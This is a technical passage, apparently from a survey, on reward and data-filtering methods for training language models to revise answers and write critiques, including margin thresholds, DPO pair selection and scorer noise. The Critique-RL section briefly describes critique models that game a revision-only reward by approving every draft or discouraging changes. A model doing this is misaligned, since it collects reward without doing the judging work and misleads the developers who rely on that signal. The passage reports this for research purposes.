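Every rule so far assumes that a revision exists, but Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, looked at whether the draft should change at all. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to revise solutions to maths word problems, pairing incorrect solutions with correct ones much as Welleck and colleagues had done. A "global" refiner rewrote the whole solution, while a "local" refiner also received a marker at the first wrong step and rewrote from there.

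The global refiners could often correct wrong drafts but could not identify which drafts were wrong. When they revised every draft on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, overall accuracy rose by at most 1 point, and it fell for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by an average of 10 points when they revised only the incorrect drafts.

The researchers used an outcome reward model for that judgement. They sampled many solutions from a model, checked each final answer and trained the reward model to predict the probability that a solution is correct. Its output is a probability, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. A value of 0.5 is supposed to mean an even chance of being right on any problem, so a fixed cut-off has a clear interpretation if the predictions are calibrated.

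For each problem, the outcome reward model scored the draft, the global revision and the local revision, and the system returned the one with the highest score. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53 to 65 percent. Some improvement would come from having three attempts to choose from, so the researchers also compared the system with the best of three fresh solutions. On GSM8K, the system did up to 9 points better. A perfect selector would have done up to 13 points better, so the reward model's errors still lowered accuracy. On a balanced set of right and wrong GSM8K solutions, the 13-billion-parameter reward model classified 85 percent correctly.

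The outcome reward model was less reliable at finding where a solution went wrong. Given a partial solution, it estimates whether the model that supplied its training data would finish correctly. If that model usually fails at division, the estimate can drop as soon as a problem calls for division, even without a mistake. Havrilla and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model with a different labelling rule. They generated eight continuations from each step and labelled the step valid if at least one reached the right answer. For the larger model, this raised accuracy at judging individual GSM8K steps from 73 to 81 percent but lowered accuracy on final answers from 85 to 80 percent. They used the stepwise model to locate errors and the original one to decide which solution to keep.

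Another approach is to train the language model itself not to revise without a reason. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise their reasoning while still writing it, using a reward that works like a margin rule with a neutral band. For each prompt, the model also wrote several answers without revision, and a language-model judge scored all the answers from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The revised answer received +1 if its score was above the average unrevised score by more than a tolerance, −1 if it was below by more than the tolerance, and −0.5 otherwise.

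Suppose the unrevised answers average 0.60 and the tolerance is 0.10 (invented numbers). A revised answer at 0.75 gets a reward of +1, one at 0.65 gets −0.5 and one at 0.45 gets −1. The small gain at 0.65 is penalized because it could be noise and the revision used extra text. Averaging several answers gives a steadier baseline than a single draft, which may be unusually good or bad. With this reward as one part of its training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 41.6 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy rose by 8.2 percent across ten datasets. The experiment does not show how much of this improvement came from the penalty for small changes.

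### Four outcomes when answers can be checked

On maths and coding tasks, a program can often check the answer, and some methods from 2026 use that check instead of a reward model. A revision can correct a wrong answer, leave it wrong, keep a right answer right, or make a right answer wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the margin is zero whenever correctness doesn't change, so a margin rule can't distinguish an answer that stays right from one that stays wrong.

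Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, gave each outcome its own reward. They had found that over 90 percent of revisions in the long reasoning of existing models did not change whether the answer was correct. Their rewards were meant to encourage fixes, discourage pointless revisions and discourage harmful ones most. The table combines the revision rewards listed in the paper's appendix with the separate reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and omits a reward for correct formatting.

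| Outcome | Revision reward | Total with final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Still wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Still right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Broken | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A model that doesn't revise gets no revision reward or penalty, so its total is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Revising a right answer therefore always costs at least half a point. If the answer is wrong and the chance of fixing it is q, revising has an expected total of

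0.9q − 0.3(1 − q) = 1.2q − 0.3

This is positive only if q is above 25 percent, so the scheme sets an implicit threshold on the chance of a successful fix rather than on a score.

According to the paper's description, breaking a right answer should earn a lower revision reward than leaving it right, but the listed value for both is −0.5. The final-answer reward is still a full point lower for the broken answer, so training does penalise it more heavily.

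Across eight benchmarks, the method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 43.6 to 48.0, compared with 46.6 for reinforcement learning without the structured stages. Merely prompting models to criticise and revise their answers lowered the Qwen model's average to 38.4, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 24.7 to 8.6.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used the check to filter training data instead of grading each outcome. After checking a model's answer to a question, the researchers prompted the model to start over if the answer was wrong or to rephrase it if it was right. They kept the new version only if its final answer was correct. This works like a cut-off rule, since fixed answers and answers that stayed right both pass. Welleck's pairing rule would keep only the fixed answers from this data.

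The researchers fine-tuned on about 6,000 of these examples, keeping the original attempt in each so that the model could learn to correct it. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on eight maths and coding benchmarks from 49.8 to 57.6 percent. Fine-tuning only on correct first attempts, drawn from a larger set of 15,000 questions, raised it to 54.3 percent. In a second stage, He and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's revisions to guide its first attempts word by word, which raised accuracy to 60.3 percent and roughly halved the length of its answers.

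A correctness check needs a reference answer, which a cover letter or a refusal to help with a crime doesn't have. For such tasks, developers still need a trained reward model or a language-model judge. DPO can limit the damage from badly scaled scores because it uses them only to select pairs and label the better response. A revision that leads by 1.5 points gets the same label as one that leads by 15, but scores that rank the wrong response higher still produce a reversed pair.

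## Labelling critiques by the revisions they produce

Developers can also use revision scores to label the critiques that led to the revisions. If the revisions written from one critique score higher than those written from another, the first critique was probably more useful. Developers can use these labels to train a critique model, a language model that writes critiques.

Suppose the draft cover letter that scored 1.6 receives two critiques. Critique A recommends cutting a paragraph that repeats the CV and describing one project in its place. Critique B recommends a more enthusiastic tone. A language model writes three revisions from each critique, and a reward model scores all six (the numbers are invented).

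| Critique | Revision scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: describe one project | 1.9, 2.4, 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B: sound more enthusiastic | 1.8, 1.5, 1.8 | 1.7 |

A becomes the chosen critique and B the rejected one in a preference pair, which can be used to train the critique model with DPO. The label doesn't depend on the draft's score, so it doesn't show whether A led to an improvement over the draft. If the averages had been 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B, both well below the draft's score, A would still be the chosen critique.

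### MultiCritique's revision filter

In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (2024), Lan, Zhang and colleagues used revision scores to check labels they had obtained another way. In their pipeline, MultiCritique, four language models each listed the separate flaws they found in a response. GPT-4 sorted every criticism into one of seven quality categories, each with a severity score for the criticism's own faults. It also merged the sound criticisms into a summary critique, which got a total severity of 0. The researchers paired critiques of the same response if their total severities differed by more than 5, and labelled the critique with the lower total as the chosen one.

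GPT-4 could misjudge a critique, so the researchers tested each pair of critiques by the revisions they produced. Four 7-billion-parameter models each wrote eight revisions from each critique, and a 20-billion-parameter reward model scored the 32 results. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen critique's revisions had the higher average score. For mathematical problems, they checked the revised answers against the correct ones instead. The filter required no minimum margin and left about 19,700 pairs.

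The researchers used the pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter critique model with reinforcement learning, once with the filter and once without. GPT-4 graded the critiques and the revisions out of 10.

| Critique model | Critique quality | Revision quality | Maths and coding revisions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.71 | 5.78 | 19.33% |
| Trained on filtered pairs | 6.07 | 6.33 | 19.26% |
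| Trained on unfiltered pairs | 4.84 | 5.99 | 18.79% |

Without the filter, training made the critiques worse. The filter prevented this, but the pass rate for maths and coding still barely moved.

### Critique utility

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, stopped judging critiques directly and trained on revision outcomes alone. Their method, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), relies on a quantity called critique utility, the probability that a revision written from a critique is better than the draft:

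CU(c) = P(revision written from c is preferred to the draft)

The researchers estimated each critique's utility by sampling. A critique model wrote four critiques of each draft, and the model that had written the draft produced five revisions from each critique. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, acting as judge, compared every revision with the draft twice, swapping their order the second time because judges can favour a position. A win for the revision counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the critique's utility was the average of its ten results. This required 40 judgements per draft, or 320,000 for the 8,000 drafts used for each critique model.

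Utility counts wins and ignores their size. Five slight improvements give a utility of 1, while four large improvements and one failure give 0.8.

RCO trains on the utilities themselves instead of turning them into pairs. Its target multiplies each critique's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(CU/β), where CU is the critique's utility and β was set to 0.1. If two critiques start out equally likely and have utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target makes the better one about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the other.

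The researchers tested the method on prompts from new datasets and used GPT-4 to compare the revisions with the drafts. The table gives average utility, multiplied by 100, for a critique model based on Llama 3 8B. The middle column is for a version trained with DPO on the Qwen judge's direct preferences between critiques.

| Task | Original model | Direct preferences | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
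| Summarisation | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| Mathematics | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 |
| Coding | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| Average | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

RCO also raised the average for the four other critique models in the experiment, by 8 to 15 points. Some of the improvement was on tasks with checkable answers. When revisions were based on critiques from the RCO version of Llama instead of the original, their accuracy rose from 58.1 to 71.0 percent on the maths set GSM8K, but only from 39.3 to 41.1 percent on the coding set MBPP.

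Human evaluators compared the RCO critiques with those from the direct-preference model on 200 responses. They preferred the RCO critiques 38.0 percent of the time and the direct-preference critiques 29.5 percent, with the rest ties. For the resulting revisions, the figures were 47.5 and 27.0 percent. On question answering, the evaluators preferred the direct-preference critiques but the RCO revisions, although each task had only 40 responses. In one case, the direct-preference model recommended citing academic studies, which reads as good advice, but the reviser could not follow it and hallucinated.

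### Comparing preference judges

Yu and colleagues repeated the training with other judges instead of Qwen. The table compares each judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two responses, with the average utility of the critique model it helped train.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench accuracy | Critique utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | language-model judge | 84.6% | 84.7 |
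| Qwen2.5-72B | language-model judge | 86.1% | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | specialised language-model judge | 89.3% | 83.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | reward model | 90.1% | 83.6 |
| The Llama critique model itself | language-model judge | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| PairRM | reward model | 54.2% | 77.5 |

The Skywork figure may be too high, since its scores on the five tasks average 81.5. Even so, a judge right 70 percent of the time did nearly as well as one right 90 percent of the time. PairRM, which was close to chance on the benchmark, still produced a critique model slightly better than the original. Telling a revision from its draft may be easier than the benchmark's comparisons, and averaging ten judgements removes some errors.

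### How errors reverse a ranking

Yu and colleagues named the utility estimate as a main limitation. They thought that four critiques and five revisions might be too few, but sampling more would take more compute. With ten judgements per critique, changing one judgement from a loss to a win adds 0.1 to the utility, which multiplies the critique's weight in the training target by about 2.7. When they cut the sample to two critiques with one revision each, results fell slightly but remained better than those from training on direct preferences.

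In the cover letter example, suppose that critique A leads to an average true quality of 2.0 over many revisions and critique B to 1.6, on the reward model's scale, so A is better by 0.4. The label, however, is based on one revision from each. The reviser uses A poorly and produces a letter with a true quality of 1.5, which the reward model scores at 1.4. It does unusually well with B, producing a letter with a true quality of 1.8, which the reward model scores at 2.1. B therefore wins by 0.7, and the error comes partly from the reviser and partly from the reward model.

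More revisions make such accidents less likely. Suppose the true quality of revisions from one critique has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the two are independent and normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. With n revisions per critique, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). The middle column below gives the chance that B's average is higher.

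| Revisions per critique | Independent errors only | Reward model also overrates B's revisions by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 56% |
| 5 | 26% | 62% |
| 32 | 5% | 79% |

In the last column, the reward model overrates enthusiastic writing, so every revision from B gets an extra 0.6 points. The measured averages approach 2.0 for A and 2.2 for B, and more revisions make the wrong ranking more certain because all of B's revisions share the error.

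The reviser can also cause shared errors. If one model cannot carry out A's suggestion, all of its revisions will suffer, even though another model might use it well. Lan and colleagues used four revisers partly for this reason, but all four were small models and may have had similar weaknesses. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that outcome-based rewards for critiques are noisy and that repeated sampling reduces the noise.

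### Improvement without a useful critique

A model may improve a draft on its second attempt regardless of the critique. In the RCO experiments, revisions written without any critique had an average utility of 72.6. The original Llama critique model scored 75.8, only about 3 points better than no critique, and another untrained critique model scored 63.6, worse than no critique.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* measured this effect on writing tasks by holding the drafts and the reviser fixed and changing only the critique. The drafts averaged 72.33 points.

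| What the reviser received | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| The critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain from the matching critique would have occurred without it. This part cancels when a developer compares two critiques of the same draft, because it appears in both averages, but not when the developer compares a critique's revisions only with the draft. The critique accounted for a larger share of the gain in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trained models to act as agents. Early in training, a second attempt guided by a critique raised the reward by 2.82, compared with 0.32 for a fresh attempt without one.

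The matching critiques in the writing experiment came from a model trained with a more detailed reward. A language-model judge read the prompt, draft, critique and revision, and graded whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect improved. Critique models trained with simpler rewards produced smaller gains, 2.11 when rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 when rewarded only for the quality of their critiques.

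### Helpful critiques and accurate judgements

A critique often includes a verdict on whether the draft is right and advice on improving it, and training can improve one without the other.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. The model's accuracy at judging solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 51.8 to 80.6 percent. But its critiques barely helped the reviser, which solved 14.4 percent of the problems before revision and 15.0 percent after. The critiques often located an error but gave no specific advice on correcting it.

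The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward for both abilities:

reward = verdict + λ × share of revisions that are correct

The verdict term is 1 if the critique model judges the draft correctly and 0 otherwise. The revision term applies only when the draft is wrong and the critique model recognises this. The reviser then makes eight attempts, so if three are correct and λ is 1, the reward is 1.375. Because the revisions took a lot of compute, the researchers trained on verdicts alone for 600 steps, with λ at 0, then added the revision term for another 300.

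This raised accuracy after revision on the 2025 AIME to 21.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent when the second phase also rewarded only verdicts. For a stronger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, adding the revision phase raised accuracy from 55.1 to 56.3 percent on the 2025 AIME but lowered it from 73.5 to 72.8 percent on the 2024 AIME.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found the opposite problem when they rewarded only the revision's outcome. A reward of 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one produced overly cautious critique models that encouraged the reviser to leave answers alone, which protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones. A reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one produced critique models that fixed more wrong answers but also turned more right answers into wrong ones. Each reward made the critique model better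 at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Neither reward measures whether the critique's verdict is correct. A critique model that approves every draft earns the full simpler reward whenever the draft was already right and the reviser leaves it unchanged.

Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts, and the second adds a reward based on revisions and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. The table gives results on the MATH problem set for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. CTRL, an earlier method, rewards only revision outcomes.

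| Critique model | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (draft only) | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Verdict stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Verdict training alone produced much better verdicts than CTRL but no better revisions. Training with both stages improved the advice as well as the verdicts. When the researchers supplied the correct verdict, so that only the advice mattered, accuracy after revision was 53.3 percent with Critique-RL and 50.2 percent with CTRL.

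Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 600 critiques from their trained model that had led to a wrong answer being fixed, and it rated 93.3 percent of them as high quality. Labelling by outcome would have credited the remaining 6.7 percent despite their faults.

Critique models can improve at both advice and judgement. RCO never rewards verdicts, yet it raised the Llama critique model's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.7 to 77.6 percent. However, RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better of two responses, and a model can do this well without being able to tell whether a single answer is right. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, combines rewards for advice and judgement, and treats feedback that brings no observable improvement as neutral.

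Xi and colleagues used a reward model to score each draft and revision of news summaries, which have no answer key. They rewarded the critique model for predicting the draft's score and for advice that raised the revision's score. The average prediction error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a 10-point scale. Revised summaries scored 20.81 on the reward model's own scale, compared with 19.94 using an untrained critique model. As in the toxicity experiment by Welleck and colleagues, the same scorer supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect the scorer's biases.

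## Minimum margins between draft and revision

Raising the margin threshold removes wrong labels, because a small score increase is more likely than a large one to be a scoring error. It also removes correct labels and changes the kinds of revision left in the data.

### What a noisy scorer keeps

A simple model gives a sense of the trade. Suppose the true gains from revision follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 69 percent of revisions are real improvements. The scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

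margin = true gain + error

The margins then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Half of their variance is error, so the best estimate of the true gain lies halfway between the margin m and the overall mean:

expected true gain = 0.5 + 0.5(m − 0.5) = 0.25 + 0.5m

For a margin of 2, the estimated true difference in quality is 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the revision is truly better 96 percent of the time. The table applies this model to 1,000 revisions.

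| Margin threshold | Revisions kept | Kept but not better | Chance of a true improvement exactly at the threshold | Average margin of those kept | Average true gain of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 309 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 638 | 89 | 64% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 362 | 21 | 86% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 144 | 2 | 96% | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Each increase in the threshold removes more correct labels per wrong label than the one before. Raising it from 0 to 1 removes nearly 70 wrong labels and about 210 correct ones, or three correct labels for every wrong one. Raising it from 1 to 2 removes another 19 wrong labels and about 200 correct ones, or more than ten correct labels for every wrong one.

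The surviving revisions also look better than they are. At a threshold of 2, their average margin is 2.7 but their average true gain is only 1.6, because the filter favours revisions that scored high by luck. A developer who quoted the average margin of a filtered dataset as its average improvement would overstate the improvement.

These percentages differ from the Bradley–Terry ones, in which a margin of 1 means a 73 percent chance that a judge picks the revision. This model gives the chance that the revision is truly better, and accounts for the fact that most revisions help.

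A more accurate scorer would let more revisions through without making the labels less reliable. If the standard deviation of the error were 0.5 instead of 1, a threshold of 1 would keep 33 percent of revisions, and a revision exactly at the threshold would be a true improvement 98 percent of the time. With the noisier scorer, a threshold of 2 keeps only 14 percent, and a revision exactly at that threshold is slightly less likely to be a true improvement. Averaging four scorers would halve the standard deviation of the error, but only if their errors were independent.

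### A scorer that favours revisions

Now suppose the scorer also gives every revision an undeserved extra point, perhaps because revisions tend to be longer. A measured margin of 1 is then equivalent to a margin of 0 without the extra point. A threshold of 1 therefore keeps 64 percent of revisions instead of 36 percent, and a revision exactly at the threshold is a true improvement 64 percent of the time instead of 86 percent. A threshold of 0 keeps 86 percent of revisions, and one exactly at the threshold is a true improvement only 36 percent of the time.

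Raising the threshold by 1 would cancel the bias, but the developer has to know that it exists. The developer can't detect it from the scores alone, because it raises the average margin from 0.5 to 1.5, just as a real one-point improvement in the revisions would. Asking people to compare drafts and revisions near the threshold would help to distinguish bias from improvement. The developer could instead keep a fixed share of revisions, such as the 36 percent with the largest margins. A constant bias doesn't change their order, so the same revisions would pass.

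Neither remedy works if the bias affects only some revisions. Suppose half of all revisions have a feature that earns the extra point but has nothing to do with quality. These revisions make up 57 percent of the data at a threshold of 0, 64 percent at 1 and 71 percent at 2. Raising the threshold still reduces the number of wrong labels, but it makes the irrelevant feature more common in the data, and a model trained on that data may learn to produce it.

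### Which revisions survive

Large margins usually require a bad draft. In the earlier example, the draft tax answer scored −2.0, while the draft cover letter already scored 1.6. Extensive rewrites are also more likely to produce large margins, because they change many features that can affect the score. A strict threshold therefore tends to keep bad drafts that were greatly improved and remove small corrections to good ones.

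A minimum margin can remove most small corrections even when all of them are real improvements. Suppose half the revisions are small corrections with a true gain of 0.5 and half are rewrites with a true gain of 2, and the scorer's error again has a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 0, 69 percent of the corrections pass, and they make up 41 percent of the data. At a threshold of 2, only 7 percent pass, and they make up 12 percent. A model trained on the stricter dataset would see many examples of avoiding terrible answers but few of getting details right.

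The size of a correction is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing L[0] to L[-1] in the Python answer alters very little text but makes a wrong answer right. Zhou and colleagues, who used that example, found that a language-model judge often gave such similar responses equal or nearly equal scores when it graded them as an ordinary pair.

Giving the judge more context made the margins more useful. The judge received the original answer's score and the conversation in which it had explained the fault and made the edit, then scored the edited answer on the same scale. Reward models trained on these scores averaged 78.7 percent on RewardBench, compared with 75.8 percent for those trained on the ordinary pair scores. The extra context may also have inflated some margins, because the judge was grading its own edit after arguing that the original needed one.

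### An experiment with five thresholds

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the margin threshold matters for answers their teacher model had edited. They set the minimum edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) to 0, which removed only answers the teacher had returned unchanged. They then varied the minimum rise in score.

The scorer was the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompted to grade answers from 1 to 10. It was not a trained reward model, so a margin of 3 here is not comparable with 3 points on a Bradley–Terry scale. The researchers combined the surviving pairs with ordinary preference pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on them. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

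| Category | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| Hard chat | 52.4 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 52.6 |
| Safety | 79.1 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| Reasoning | 81.2 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| Average | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 79.9 |

Performance peaked at a threshold of 3 and was lower at both ends of the range. The researchers suggested that low thresholds let in edits that had not improved the answer enough, while high ones removed the subtle pairs that teach a reward model to make fine distinctions. The noise model has the same trade-off.

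The peak at a threshold of 3 is weak evidence for choosing that value, because it is only 0.3 points above the results for 2 and 4, and each threshold has a single result. The paper's average of 79.2 for a threshold of 0 appears to be a mistake, since the four category scores at that threshold average 76.9. If the category scores are right, requiring a substantial margin improved accuracy by about 3 points, mostly in the reasoning category. The drop in hard chat from 55.0 to 52.6 at the highest threshold fits the explanation about subtle pairs, although safety improved at the same step.

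The researchers used the margins in training as well as in the filter. Their loss was the squared difference between two gaps:

loss = [(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − (s(chosen) − s(rejected))]²

Here r is the score from the reward model being trained and s is the teacher's score. If the teacher gave L[0] a 3 and L[-1] a 9, the loss would be lowest when the reward model also scored them 6 points apart. Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with this one raised average accuracy from 71.8 to 75.7 percent before the researchers added any revised answers. Like soft labels, this kind of loss is an alternative to discarding small improvements.

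*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, instead of ratings. With little training data, this gave a win rate 17 percentage points higher than that of a version of DPO that used the margins between a dataset's own ratings.

### Ties and rounding

Sometimes the measured margin is exactly zero. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, collected five responses to each prompt from four models of different sizes and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. An exact tie occurred in 444 of the 3,854 complete groups (11.5 percent).

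The researchers attributed the ties to bfloat16, a compact number format that many language models use to save memory. It has only about eight binary digits of precision, so the gaps between the values it can represent grow with the size of the number. Scores can change only in steps of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.25 between 32 and 64. The median score in this dataset was 14.56, and 5 percent of responses scored above 36. Two responses that would score 20.01 and 20.05 at higher precision would both be rounded to 20.

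A threshold smaller than the rounding step therefore has little meaning. Near a score of 20, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1 both require a margin of at least 0.125. A rule that keeps margins greater than zero discards ties, while one that keeps margins of zero or more labels ties as improvements, including any "revision" that repeats the draft.

Haldar and colleagues wanted clear rankings, so they kept a group only if each response scored at least 0.5 points above the next. This margin was small compared with the median gap of 17.93 between the best and worst responses, but only 2,279 of the 3,854 groups met it. Each group had four gaps between adjacent responses, and all four had to be large enough. If the gaps were independent, this loss would occur if about 12 percent of them were too small. A developer who required a minimum gain in every round of revision would face the same problem, especially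 in later rounds, when there is less left to improve.

The filter also changed the mix of prompts. Only 43 percent of the 1,200 prompts sampled from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, reached the final dataset, compared with 68 percent of those from UltraChat, a set of general conversations. A few prompts dropped out before the margin filter, but too few to explain the difference. Many FLAN tasks have short, definite answers, so the models probably gave similar responses more often. As a result, the share of FLAN prompts fell from 30 to 23 percent, though the researchers had not set out to remove them.

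### Large and small margins in DPO data

Studies of DPO data give conflicting advice about margins, partly because they measure different gaps and widen them in different ways.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) favours large margins, but not the largest possible. The researchers generated 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. Pairs with small margins trained poorly. The best results came from pairing a chosen response at the top of the range, or two standard deviations above the prompt's average, with a rejected response two standard deviations below the average. If a prompt's scores averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the rejected response would score about −0.6. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response, which would typically score around −1.2 if the scores were normally distributed, gave weaker results.

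Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples makes a minimum margin easier to pass by luck, as does keeping the best of several revisions. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring if their scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all eight were equally good and the scorer's errors were independent and normally distributed, the top and bottom scores would differ on average by 2.85 standard deviations of the error. A standard deviation of 0.07 would therefore produce an average gap of about 0.2. The researchers also barred highly repetitive reconstructions from being the preferred one in a pair.

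A margin can grow because the chosen response is better or because the rejected one is worse. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They used a reward model to build six datasets from the same collection of prompts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. The table gives the average scores in each dataset and the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its answers with those of a reference model and adjusts for length.

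| Score of chosen response | Margin over rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Widening the margin without changing the chosen responses raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the margin about the same raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Good chosen responses with a margin of 1.92 did better than slightly worse ones with a margin of 4.51.

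This is a reason not to treat the margin as a measure of a pair's value. A margin threshold treats the packing list and the tax answer alike. But if their scores are comparable across prompts, the experiment suggests that the packing list is the more useful example because it ended with the higher score.

Pan and colleagues also derived the model that DPO would produce under ideal conditions. For any response y, its probability is proportional to

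[P(y among chosen) / P(y among rejected)]^(1/β) × P(y from the starting model)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The model should produce a response more often if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Once the two groups are clearly different, making the rejected responses even worse mostly changes the ratio for responses that are rare among the chosen ones anyway.

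In a revision dataset, the rejected drafts usually come from the starting model, so if β is 1, the two probabilities cancel, and the trained model would produce each response exactly as often as it appears among the revisions. Developers commonly use much smaller values, such as 0.1, which exaggerate the differences between revisions and drafts. The formula assumes that chosen and rejected responses are independent, but a revision depends on its draft, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

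The rejected response may matter more when the chosen one comes from the model itself. Pan and colleagues got a win rate of 35.8 percent by fine-tuning on chosen responses alone, close to the 37.6 percent from a form of DPO that also used rejected responses from the model in training. Their chosen responses included answers from other models, from which the model could learn something new. Zhao and colleagues used the model's own samples as chosen responses, and found that fine-tuning on them alone helped only marginally and that most of the gain required DPO. Revisions that a model writes for itself are closer to these samples, so the contrast with the draft may matter more for them.

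Some studies that recommend small margins are using a different measurement. DPO has its own implicit margin, which depends on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed since training began:

m = β [log(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]

The margin m measures how much more the model in training favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the starting model does. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that each pair affects the update in proportion to a weight, σ(−m), which falls as m grows. At the start of training, m is 0 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, even if a reward model separates one pair by 0.1 points and another by 10. When m reaches 2, the weight is 0.12.

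*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with a small implicit margin, because they are harder for the model and produce larger updates. This is compatible with requiring a large margin from a reward model, which might score L[-1] far above L[0] while the model in training still barely distinguishes them. The recommendation depends on correct labels, though, because larger updates also amplify labelling errors.

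A theoretical analysis, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025), recommends pairs in which the reward scores and the model's own probabilities both clearly favour the same response. Such pairs make training converge faster, but the model may learn little from a dataset of pairs it already orders correctly.

The best margin also depends on the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that reduces the influence of pairs whose gap is above a limit. The researchers set the limit at a percentile of the gaps in each dataset, and the same percentile gave very different limits across datasets. On a dataset with small gaps, raising the percentile to 99.9 sharply lowered performance and led to repetitive text. On one with large gaps, lowering it to 95 weakened the results. A threshold that worked in one project is therefore a poor default for another, even if both use the same reward model.

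### Re-scoring public preference datasets

Developers can also apply a reward model to existing preference pairs and look for negative margins, where the rejected response scores higher. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues did this for five public datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). The reward model's scores matched only 70 to 80 percent of the labels in four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer). HelpSteer's margins clustered around zero, which suggests that many of its pairs contain responses of similar quality. Agreement was higher on the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise.

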